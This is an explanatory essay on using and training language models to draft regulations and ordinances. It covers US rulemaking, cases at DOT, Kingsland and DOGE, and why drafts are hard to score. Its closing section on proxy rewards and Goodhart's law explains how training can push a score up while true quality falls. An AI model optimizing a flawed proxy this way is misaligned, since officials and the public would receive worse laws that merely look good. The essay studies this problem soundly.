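# Training AI to help draft regulations when no one can score the drafts

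## How is a regulation written, and how is a language model trained?

A regulation, or rule, is binding law that a government agency writes under the authority of a statute. Officials have begun to use language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, to draft regulations, bills and local ordinances. Developers improve these models by giving them feedback on their output. In mathematics, a program can often provide that feedback by checking the answer. No program can check whether a regulation is a good law, so developers training a model to draft regulations need other evidence of quality, such as experts' opinions, public comments or the outcome of lawsuits. The way governments write rules determines where that evidence comes from and when it arrives.

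### Statutes, regulations and ordinances

A legislature passes statutes but often leaves the details for an agency to set by regulation, partly because agencies have technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A valid regulation is as binding as a statute. City and county councils pass ordinances, which apply only locally, usually under powers that a state grants. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they interpret a rule but does not have the force of law. In an example from the Department of Transportation's *Rulemaking Process*, a ban on flying within 20 miles of a thunderstorm is a rule, while the agency's explanation of what counts as a thunderstorm is guidance.

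A US federal rule has two parts. The rule text binds people and enters the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. The preamble is the agency's published explanation, which courts read when they review the rule. Under the eCFR's *Preamble requirements*, the agency must write the preamble for a reader "who is not an expert in the subject area".

Rule text consists of provisions, each a single duty, permission, ban, condition or exemption. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 374,026 provisions from 22,400 final rules, about 17 per rule, for *DOCKET*, a dataset of US rulemaking from 2016 to 2026. They left the agencies' reasoning for later work. Courts can overturn a rule because its explanation is poor, so a drafting model would have to write both the provisions and the explanation well.

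### One US rule, from statute to lawsuit

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for writing regulations at US agencies. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates pipelines, took its 2022 rule on emergency shut-off valves through every stage of that procedure. The rule is titled *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards*.

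The rule originated with a gas pipeline rupture in San Bruno, California, in September 2010. The fire killed eight people. The operator took 95 minutes to isolate the broken section, partly because a crew had to travel to the valves. In the Pipeline Safety Act of 2011, Congress told PHMSA to require automatic or remote-controlled valves on new and entirely replaced transmission pipelines, "if appropriate" and where feasible.

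An agency needs this kind of authority before it can write a binding rule, and the authority can be broad or narrow. The Department of Transportation explains that Congress could let an agency set minimum safety standards for cars, or could require airbags in every car and specify the standard and the deadline. The valve mandate fell between the two. PHMSA still had to decide what "entirely replaced" meant, how far apart the valves could be and how fast they had to close. It defined "entirely replaced" as 2 or more miles of new pipe within any 5-mile stretch over 24 months, and required valves to close within 30 minutes after the operator identifies a rupture. A drafting model would have to put choices like these into words, and it would end up making some of them itself where its instructions didn't cover them.

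The agency then drafts a proposed rule. If the proposal is "significant", it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, before publication. A rule can be significant because it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or because it raises new legal or policy issues. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies, examines the analysis of costs and benefits, and checks that the rule fits the President's policies. The public cannot see the draft during the review. OIRA's guide, *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, says that a review is normally limited to 90 days and lists the grounds on which the office can return a rule, which include weak analysis and conflict with the President's priorities. A model trained on OIRA's decisions would therefore learn political priorities as well as standards of quality.

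The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extended the review to independent regulatory agencies, which earlier presidents had left out. An October 2025 memo cut the maximum review time to 28 days for deregulatory rules that rest on a factual record, and to 14 days for repeals of rules the agency considers unlawful on their face, according to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025).

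PHMSA published its valve proposal in February 2020 in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Section 553 of the APA (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*) requires such a notice to cite the agency's legal authority and to give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. The agency must then let people submit written "data, views, or arguments". The comment period is typically at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Department of Transportation generally allows 60. This procedure is called notice and comment.

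PHMSA received about 30 submissions. Most supported the aim of the rule, but industry groups argued that the agency's cost estimate of $3.1 million a year was far too low. Some also asked for an exemption for gathering pipelines, which collect gas or oil from wells. Two advisory committees also reviewed the proposal, an extra step that pipeline law requires. An agency must give reasons for its decision and answer the significant comments in the preamble to the final rule, but it does not count comments as votes. If it wants to make a change that the public could not reasonably have anticipated, it must publish a second notice and take comments again.

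After another OIRA review, PHMSA published the final rule in April 2022, more than eleven years after the fire. The agency now estimated the cost at $5.9 million a year and gave no figure for the benefits. The rule exempted lower-pressure gas gathering lines but still covered higher-pressure ones. The APA normally requires at least 30 days before a rule takes effect, and PHMSA allowed about six months.

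Two trade associations sued over the gathering lines. In *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation*, Ginsburg (2023) wrote for a federal appeals court that PHMSA had published nothing about the rule's costs and benefits for those lines until the final rule, when it was too late to comment. The advisory committees had noticed the same gap and recommended leaving gathering lines for a later rule. The court struck the rule down for gathering lines and left the rest in force.

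The rule also contained a stray comma. PHMSA had meant to exempt gas pipelines in "Class 1 or Class 2 locations", which are less populated, if a rupture would affect only a small area, but the comma after "Class 1" led some readers to think that every pipeline in a Class 1 location was exempt. The preamble showed the intended meaning, and PHMSA removed the comma in *Pipeline Safety* (2023), a set of corrections to the rule.

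PHMSA made those corrections without asking for comments. The APA allows this when an agency has "good cause" to find that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. According to The Regulatory Review, the October 2025 memo encourages agencies to use the same exception to repeal rules they consider plainly unlawful. If they do, there will be no public comments on those repeals to learn from.

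### How bills differ

In Congress, nonpartisan lawyers called legislative counsel draft bills to carry out the policies that members want. Members can amend the text before they vote on it. They have no general duty to explain each provision in writing or answer public comments, so a bill usually leaves less of a written record of reasons than a regulation does. The instructing official, meaning the person or body with authority to decide the policy, is the member or committee that asked for the draft in the case of a bill, and normally the head of the agency in the case of a regulation. In Britain, specialist government lawyers called the Parliamentary Counsel draft the government's bills on instructions from departments, while the departments' own lawyers draft most statutory instruments, the nearest British equivalent of US regulations. Parliament can usually approve or reject a statutory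 instrument but cannot rewrite it.

### How developers train a language model

Agencies could use AI at almost every stage of rulemaking. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists choosing subjects for rules, drafting rule text and preambles, and replying to comments as possible uses, and states the group's opposition to all of them. How well a model could do any of these jobs depends a good deal on its training, which has roughly three stages.

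In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a passage. It assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers compare those probabilities with the actual next word and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that word a little more probable. They repeat this over an enormous body of writing. A model that has processed thousands of regulations can produce text in the same form, with definitions, exemptions and cross-references in the usual places. But this stage rewards likely text, so the model learns to imitate badly drafted rules along with good ones.

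Developers then train the model on examples of the task. For drafting, each example could pair an instruction from an official with a draft that an experienced lawyer wrote in response. Someone has to write or collect these examples. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the model now learns to produce the lawyer's draft when it receives the instruction. It also picks up the lawyer's good and bad habits.

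The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own drafts, and something outside it gives each draft a number, the reward. Developers then adjust the parameters so that drafts with a higher reward become more likely. Suppose a model writes four definitions of "entirely replaced" and they earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6. In one common method, training makes the first definition more likely and the last two less likely, and it leaves the second roughly where it was. In symbols, each draft *y* written for an instruction *x* moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

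(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *r* is the draft's reward, *b* is the average reward and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that draft. The term with ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the draft more likely. If *r* is above the average the parameters move that way, and if it is below they move the opposite way. Over many rounds the model drifts towards whatever earns high numbers.

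What the model learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, or check a formal proof line by line, and return 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The check takes so little computation that it can be run millions of times, and unless the program has a fault, a high reward means a correct answer. No such program exists for most writing, so the reward has to come from people who mark or compare drafts, or from another model that imitates their judgement. That reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developers want. The training formula is the same whether the reward comes from a program or from judgement, so training will raise the score on a poor proxy as readily as on a good one.

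The valve rule raises both kinds of question. A program could confirm that the rule text states a 30-minute limit. It is much harder to determine whether 30 minutes was the right limit. Ginsburg pointed out that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who had modelled the valves for PHMSA, found no net safety benefit for gas pipelines in any scenario unless the valves closed within 10 minutes of the break. PHMSA answered that it expected operators to act faster than the rule required, and someone has to judge whether that answer is good enough.

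### Training, evaluating and checking

People can use feedback on drafts to train a model, to evaluate it before anyone relies on it, or to check a single draft. Training changes the model. An evaluation estimates how well the unchanged model will do on new work. A check applies to one draft, and people may learn little from it about the next.

Spangher and colleagues did all three on a small scale when they built their dataset. They needed a model that could tell whether two passages match, such as a comment and the provision it is about. They had a larger model label about 48,000 pairs of passages and trained small models on the labels. They then tested the small models on 2,982 pairs kept out of training. The small models scored 0.69 on F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls when a model reports false matches or misses real ones. A simpler search method scored 0.49. F1 was below 0.1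 for six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, and the evaluation set held few real matches for any of the six. The researchers sent every pair that looked at all promising back to the larger model for a final check.

A regulation could be checked in a similar way, for example by comparing the rule text with the preamble. In the valve rule, PHMSA dropped the word "mainline" from an inspection provision, so it seemed to require operators of hazardous liquid pipelines to inspect every valve twice a year, even those inside pump stations. Nothing in the preamble suggested such a change, and a careful comparison would probably have caught it. If a model had written the draft, restoring the word would have fixed the rule but left the model just as likely to drop a word next time. Developers could also run the comparison on several hundred test drafts to evaluate a model, or use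 the results as a reward to train it. They would need separate material for each purpose, because a model can score well on cases from its own training without drafting any better elsewhere.

The court issued its decision on the valve rule more than three years after PHMSA proposed the rule. Developers could use a decision like that to train or evaluate later models, but it came too late to check the draft of that rule.

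## Who already drafts laws and rules with AI?

Officials use language models for tasks ranging from background reading to writing a whole law, and a draft needs more checking when the model did more of the work. There are four levels of involvement. In research, an official asks the model for information and then writes the text. In editing, a person writes the text and the model suggests changes. In full drafting, the model writes the provisions and a person decides whether to accept them. In policymaking, the model chooses what the law will require, either because an official asked it to or because the instructions didn't specify it.

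Research help is the oldest use. Federal agencies have used AI for years to sort public comments into groups, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue (2026), in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she had used language models to examine how other states protect the data they hold. That search led her to contact the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then to introduce a bill based on California's approach. She also uploads draft bill language to the models, asks for revisions, and has another person review the result.

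Using AI for research can come close to letting it choose the policy. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes chat logs in which a city employee in Everett, Washington, uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider. ChatGPT wrote none of the ordinance in that exchange, but its answer could have affected which questions the city discussed.

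### The US Department of Transportation

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation (DOT), whose pipeline agency wrote the valve rule, planned to use its own version of Google's Gemini to write full drafts of regulations. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees.

More than 100 employees, including division heads and senior attorneys, attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter asked the audience for a topic DOT might have to regulate and typed keywords into Gemini. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens the public comment period. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the text of the rule itself.

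Attendees remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and that most of what goes into a preamble is "word salad". But a court struck down part of the valve rule because PHMSA explained the costs and benefits too late, which suggests that the content of a preamble matters. Gemini can write a fluent preamble from a few keywords, but someone still has to do the analysis that the preamble reports.

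Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a January meeting that he wanted staff to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." Developers could train or test a model against that standard only if someone wrote down what "good enough" meant, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that DOT had done so.

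DOT's staff would check the AI's drafts. Three people at the demonstration said the presenter didn't seem very concerned about hallucinations, false statements that language models present as confidently as true ones, because employees would correct them. One employee concluded that the job would become proofreading. Staff objected that rule writers need to know the subject and the relevant statutes, regulations and case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at DOT, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". DOT also had fewer people to check the drafts, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

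ProPublica found strong evidence of what DOT's leaders wanted but little evidence of what Gemini has produced. It identified one rule that DOT had drafted with AI, a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished, and its source was an employee who had attended a briefing about it. Zerzan called DOT the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that DOT was leading a wider effort, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

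DOT has since published general rules on AI, but apparently nothing about the drafting plan itself. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results that go into a final action document. The policy doesn't define "final action document" or mention rulemaking, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers a proposed rule.

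Under the same policy, DOT deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first archive any that count as official records. The deletions could destroy useful evidence. An official's instruction, the model's draft and the text the agency finally adopted would together make a good training example, and would also help anyone trying to find out where a provision came from.

The department also keeps a public list of its AI uses. The list's catalogue entry (DOT, 2026) shows an update in October 2026, but it gives the period covered as 1 October to 15 November 2025, before the Gemini demonstration.

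### Kingsland, Georgia

Much more is known about Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 residents. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used in making laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent his whole ChatGPT history, which covered 1,974 sessions on a free account from November 2023 to September 2026. Spell's habits may not be typical, but his logs include the actual instructions he typed, which are missing from almost every other case.

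In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a data center in Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He found regulations that DeKalb County, near Atlanta, was considering, and on 23 December he told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble and the standards for water, noise and generator testing.

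The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the drafting and admitted not knowing who had done it. Nobody had told the council that ChatGPT had been used in the drafting, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's findings.

Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) recounts that the ordinance allowed data centers of more than 100,000 square feet only in light and heavy industrial zones, although Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The ordinance also required closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, but let the city manager waive that requirement. The waiver could have come from DeKalb's text, ChatGPT or one of Spell's later instructions. Someone would have to compare DeKalb's text with the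 chat logs to find out, and the council had no reason to ask for either.

The city also had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell says this ordinance may not have needed one. He learned of the problem in April, at a meeting with a local environmental group, and later that day asked ChatGPT to reword an email to the group so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

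By then the ordinance mattered a good deal because, eleven days after the vote, a businessman had asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. He withdrew the request amid environmental concerns and an objection from the commander of a nearby submarine base, according to The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026).

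In a public notice, Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. Staff wanted time partly to review how the ordinance fitted the city's zoning rules, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

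Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing. The AI Governance Institute doubts that the review is thorough. It notes that some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda, and that the city adopted an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it, changing only the contact details. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because four days is plenty of time to read a policy and a careful reader may find nothing to change.

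An ordinance on backflow (dirty water running back into the drinking supply) is harder to defend. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge, and did not recognize another of the fees. Setting a fee is a policy choice, and Spell seems to have left it to ChatGPT by accepting its offer. Talking briefly with the superintendent before the vote would probably have caught both problems.

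Kingsland also shows why approval can be a poor reward for training AI. Developers could easily collect signs of approval, such as an official's "yes" or a council's vote, but in this case training on them would have rewarded ChatGPT for a zoning district that doesn't exist and a fee that the responsible official considered a mistake.

### Tools for cutting regulations

Some governments have adopted AI mainly to find rules they can remove. In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained a presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. DOGE proposed to run an AI tool over about 200,000 federal regulations, identify those that statutes no longer required, and eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations*. The tool would also draft the repeal documents,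 which attorneys would then edit.

DOGE staff presented a version called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request and shared them with FedScoop. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the set of slides and instructions that came out of that request, describes the process in detail:

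1. The model reads each section of a regulation, decides whether a statute requires it, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. HUD's policy staff mark each recommendation "agree" or "disagree" in a spreadsheet.
3. The model drafts a proposed rule that carries out the deletions, including the preamble, and attorneys edit it before it goes to the White House.
4. After the comment period, the model groups the public comments by argument. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the model drafts it within a few minutes.

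DOGE had already made some of the most important decisions in its instructions to the model, although its slides told officials that they would make all of them. The instructions ran to more than 8,000 words and included nine grounds for deleting a provision. Some grounds are legal, such as whether the provision goes beyond the statute. Others are policy judgements, such as whether the costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits, or whether the provision puts an undue burden on small businesses. When the model applies those grounds to a section, it helps choose the policy, even if a person can overrule it.

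Deletion was the default, and overruling the model to keep a provision also took more work than overruling it to delete one. The instructions asked reviewers to explain a decision to keep in three or four sentences, but a decision to delete in only about one. Spreadsheets like these would give developers thousands of expert verdicts on a model's recommendations. Such data is rare and valuable, but developers would need to treat it with caution because a busy reviewer might mark "agree" to save time.

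DOGE claimed that the tool would cut the hours needed by 93%. In its slides, it estimated that the existing process took 30 hours for each section of a regulation, divided equally between drafting the proposal, analysing comments and drafting the final rule. Both figures come from a presentation promoting the tool, so they deserve less weight than a measurement from an agency that had used it.

According to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a similar tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to rescind.

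Virginia went further in July 2025, when Glenn Youngkin, then governor, ordered every state agency to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. McQue describes the task as scanning existing rules and guidance for things to streamline, which is mostly research help. Vulcan says its software can also write proposed regulations and statutes with supporting citations. In a comment under McQue's article, Vulcan's chief executive denied working with the US Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group, which McQue had also named as clients, but did not dispute the account of Virginia.

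### Legislators and their staff

In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance written by AI, one of the earliest on record, according to Transformer. The same year, California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI, which he introduced as the first federal legislation written by AI. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and creates no duties, so a drafting error would do little harm.

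Congress has since used AI for more serious work. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with the help of an AI tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group built the tool to generate legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, which requires every provision to affect the budget if the bill is to pass the Senate by a simple majority. Reviewers can check a draft against this rule more easily than they can judge whether its provisions are good policy, because the rule is a much narrower test.

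Other cases became public through mistakes or quarrels. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida used Anthropic's model Claude for language in the annual defense bill, and the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record along with the text (Wilkins, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, 2026). In September 2026, two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued over AI before a meeting. One commissioner said AI had written all or part of some items on the meeting's agenda (WSB-TV, *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds*, 2026).

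Few officials volunteer that they have used AI to draft laws or rules, so the known cases are surely a fraction of the total. The sample is also skewed, because a politician may announce an experiment for publicity and a reporter will write about a blunder, but the public rarely hears about an ordinance that was drafted with AI, checked properly and passed without trouble. The known cases are therefore useful for learning how AI drafting goes wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

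Priestley worries that a lobbyist could use AI to write an amendment and hand it to a committee chair. If the committee adopted the text without sending it to legislative counsel, it could become law without any lawyer having read it. She knows of no case where this has happened.

### Why officials use it

The main arguments for drafting with AI are that it is fast and that it helps people who have little other help. Priestley points out that legislators in Vermont, as in many other states, have no offices and no paid staff. Spell does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (2026), written for city attorneys in Texas, says that AI can also help small cities with specialized subjects such as procurement law, and that city attorneys report saving up to 40% of their time on first drafts of resolutions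 and memoranda. That is less than half the saving DOGE promised for whole regulations, which are more complex documents.

Coglianese told McQue that a language model can help a drafter get from a blank page to a first draft, but he does not think it can supply the policy judgement that good legislation needs. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that 20-year-old interns already write a lot of legislation and AI might be an improvement on some of them. More senior staff vet the interns' drafts, and could vet an AI draft in a congressional office the same way, but the Kingsland draft went through much less vetting before the vote.

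Drafting a federal rule in 20 minutes may also save less time overall than it seems to. PHMSA took more than two years to turn its proposed valve rule into a final one. Gemini could have sped up the writing, but it could not have replaced the comment period or the advisory committees.

Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should treat a language model much like a junior employee, whose work a manager has to review properly. He concludes that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff have time to check, and should avoid using AI for tasks where checking the answer takes as long as doing the work. For instance, a lawyer can easily confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to confirm a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision.

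Ascher's advice is hardest to follow where AI is most useful. A city manager without a lawyer gains more from a competent-looking ordinance than a large legal department would, but is less likely to notice what is wrong with it. To find out how much of the checking a model could do itself, Coglianese suggests giving the same draft legislation to trained people and to language models, asking both to find the errors and inconsistencies, and comparing the results.

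## Why can a draft regulation not be scored like computer code?

When a language model writes computer code, developers can run it to see whether it works. If the code is meant to calculate postage, they can enter a parcel's weight and compare the answer with the correct charge.

Nobody can run a regulation in this way, as an invented rule shows. Suppose an agency wants to hear about gas leaks sooner, and a model drafts the following:

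> (a) An operator of a gas pipeline must report any leak above the size in paragraph (c) to the agency within 24 hours.
>
> (b) Paragraph (a) does not apply to an operator with less than 50 miles of pipeline.
>
> (c) The reportable size is [the agency's figure].

### Obstacles to scoring the rule by its results

The leak rule could be scored by whether it makes people better off, but people disagree about what that means. A safety group might judge it by the explosions it prevents, and a pipeline company by what it costs. US agencies try to compare such effects through cost-benefit analysis, which puts a dollar value on each one. The totals depend on disputed choices, such as the discount rate, which is the percentage by which analysts reduce a benefit's value for each year it is delayed. In 2023 the White House budget office replaced rates of 7% and 3% with a single rate of 2%, according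 to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Robinson, a Harvard researcher, notes that the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 guidance in January 2025, and the older rates returned.

Suppose the leak rule would prevent $1 million of damage 30 years from now. That benefit is worth $552,000 today at a discount rate of 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. If the rule cost $300,000 today, the same draft would pass a cost-benefit test at the two lower rates and fail at the highest.

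Xie found that the final 2023 guidance also kept the draft's recommendation on distributional weighting, which can count a dollar as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. The current administration has a different priority. An executive order quoted in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation* (Kay and Migueis, 2025) requires the total cost of a year's new rules, counting repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, quoted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026), argue that the official method gives no useful guidance for many rules on taxes and benefit payments.

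Even if everyone agreed on a regulation's goal, its results would take years to appear. In 2020 Congress ordered PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, to write a rule on detecting gas leaks. PHMSA released a final version, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's statement *Department of Transportation’s PHMSA Issues Advanced Leak Detection Rule*. But in August 2026 PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026) still gave no date for publishing it in the Federal Register. After a rule like this takes effect, an agency might need many more years of data to detect a change in serious accidents, because they are rare.

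Governments often don't collect that evidence. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rates how well its members evaluate laws after passing them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average for statutes in 2024 was 1.34, and only 9 of the 38 countries with data reached 2. Agencies do forecast the effects of major rules, but Resources for the Future's *Retrospective Analysis of Environmental Regulations* repeats the economist Michael Greenstone's warning that they make these forecasts at the "point when the least is known".

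Even with good data, researchers would still have to work out what the rule had caused. Suppose serious leaks fell by a fifth in the five years after the rule took effect. ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), advice from the federal body that studies agency procedure, warns that a drop in accidents after a regulation may come from new technology or a change in the market. With a reporting rule, the number of recorded leaks might even rise at first because operators had started to report them. To measure the rule's effect, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it.

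The 50-mile exemption could help, because researchers could compare operators just above the limit with operators just below it. Kay and Migueis describe a banking study that made this kind of comparison. It found that large banks, which lost income under a federal law on card fees that exempted smaller banks, recovered more than 90% of the loss by charging depositors more. Kay and Migueis also warn that firms may stay small to avoid a rule. Under the leak rule, exempt operators also wouldn't have to report their leaks, so the agency would have little data on the comparison group.

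An agency could instead choose at random which operators have to report. That would give a better comparison, but ACUS points out that treating similar companies differently may be open to legal challenge, and that some people would get less protection than others.

Training a model also requires developers to compare several drafts of the same rule. A government adopts at most one of them, so nobody finds out how the others would have worked.

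Finally, the results of a rule depend on enforcement as well as wording. *Legislative drafting* (2026), a fictional example the British government published to show how its drafters work, describes a duty on businesses to report their sales of fizzy pineapple drinks. The drafter warns that a large business may prefer to ignore the duty and pay the maximum penalty of £2,000. A computer carries out whatever code it receives, but a pipeline operator can misread the leak rule or decide that nobody will check. The same text could work well in a state with plenty of inspectors and badly in a state with few.

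### What a program, an expert and an official can each decide

Parts of the leak rule can still be scored without waiting for results. They differ in who is able to do it.

| Part of the draft | Who can decide |
|---|---|
| Paragraph (a) refers to a paragraph that exists and sets a size | A program |
| The preamble gives the same deadline and mileage as the rule text | A program |
| Readers will understand the duty in the same way | Experts in law and pipelines |
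| The statute allows the agency to require these reports | Lawyers |
| The preamble gives good reasons for the numbers | Lawyers and engineers |
| The deadline is 24 hours, the exemption stops at 50 miles, and the reportable size is right | The instructing official |

A real proposal contains all three kinds of feature. In *Property Damage Definition for Reporting Incidents on Gas Pipelines* (2026), PHMSA proposed raising the property damage threshold at which operators of oil and carbon dioxide pipelines must report an accident from $50,000 to $149,700. An earlier version had raised the threshold for written reports but not for urgent notifications to a national response center. Industry groups noticed the mismatch, and PHMSA confirmed that it was unintended. A program that compared the two provisions could have caught it.

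The proposal also clarifies that the cost of digging up undamaged pavement to reach a pipe doesn't count as property damage. Experts can judge whether the new definition makes that clear, but they can't settle whether $149,700 is the right amount. PHMSA estimates that the change would remove about five of more than 370 incident reports a year, that the average release in those five was under four gallons, and that operators would save a total of $5,235 a year. The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund objected that fewer reports would make the database less useful and weaken public oversight. Both sides could accept all of PHMSA's estimates and still disagree, because they value the lost information differently.

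Some features move from one category to another on closer inspection. The leak rule doesn't specify whether the 24 hours begin when the leak starts, when it is discovered or when the operator confirms its size. An expert can spot the gap, but the official has to choose the starting point, because an early start favors speed and a late one favors accurate reports. The drafter in the pineapple example finds a similar problem with an exemption for businesses with a turnover below £1 million, since a business might not know until the end of the year whether it had been covered. An operator that buys pipeline mid-year could have the same difficulty with the 50-mile limit.

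Officials must also explain the numbers they choose. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down parts of another PHMSA rule because the agency had not adequately justified its threshold for treating cracks in pipes as urgent, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. So although an official chooses the 24-hour limit, experts can judge the reasons for it.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, suggest a way to separate the two jobs. They argue that an agency may be on firmer legal ground if a model proposes three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the agency chooses one, than if it adopts a model's single proposal without further explanation. For the leak rule, the model could compare deadlines of 12, 24 and 48 hours. Experts could then mark the accuracy of the comparison without having to agree on the best deadline.

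### Why a high score can mislead

Suppose developers ask experts to give each draft of the leak rule a single score. The score will contain some error, because an expert may be tired or may overlook a flaw. In symbols,

*S* = *Q* + *E*

where *S* is the score, *Q* is the draft's true quality and *E* is the error. Suppose that *Q* and *E* are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. An average draft then has a quality of 0, and quality and error vary by equal amounts.

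Under these assumptions, a draft that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Since *Q* and *E* have identical distributions, neither is likely to have contributed more to the score than the other. Their expected values must therefore be equal, and they have to add up to 2. The general formula is

expected quality = *S* × variance of *Q* ÷ (variance of *Q* + variance of *E*)

so if the error had three times the variance of quality, a score of 2 would imply an expected quality of 0.5.

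The gap grows when developers pick the best of many drafts. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a model writes 100 drafts, the top score will average about 3.5, but the quality of the winning draft will average about 1.8. A developer who could see quality directly would get a draft averaging about 2.5. The winner is still far better than a typical draft, so a noisy score is useful as long as nobody mistakes the 3.5 for the draft's actual quality.

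This fairly reassuring result depends on errors following a bell curve, in which huge errors almost never happen. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with bell-curve errors, the link between score and quality weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are more common, the link can reverse, and pushing the score higher then makes the true result worse, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes. Both analyses rely at least partly on the assumption that errors are independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the size of the rare errors still matters a great deal. In drafting, a very large error might be a nearly perfect score for a rule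 that the agency has no legal power to make.

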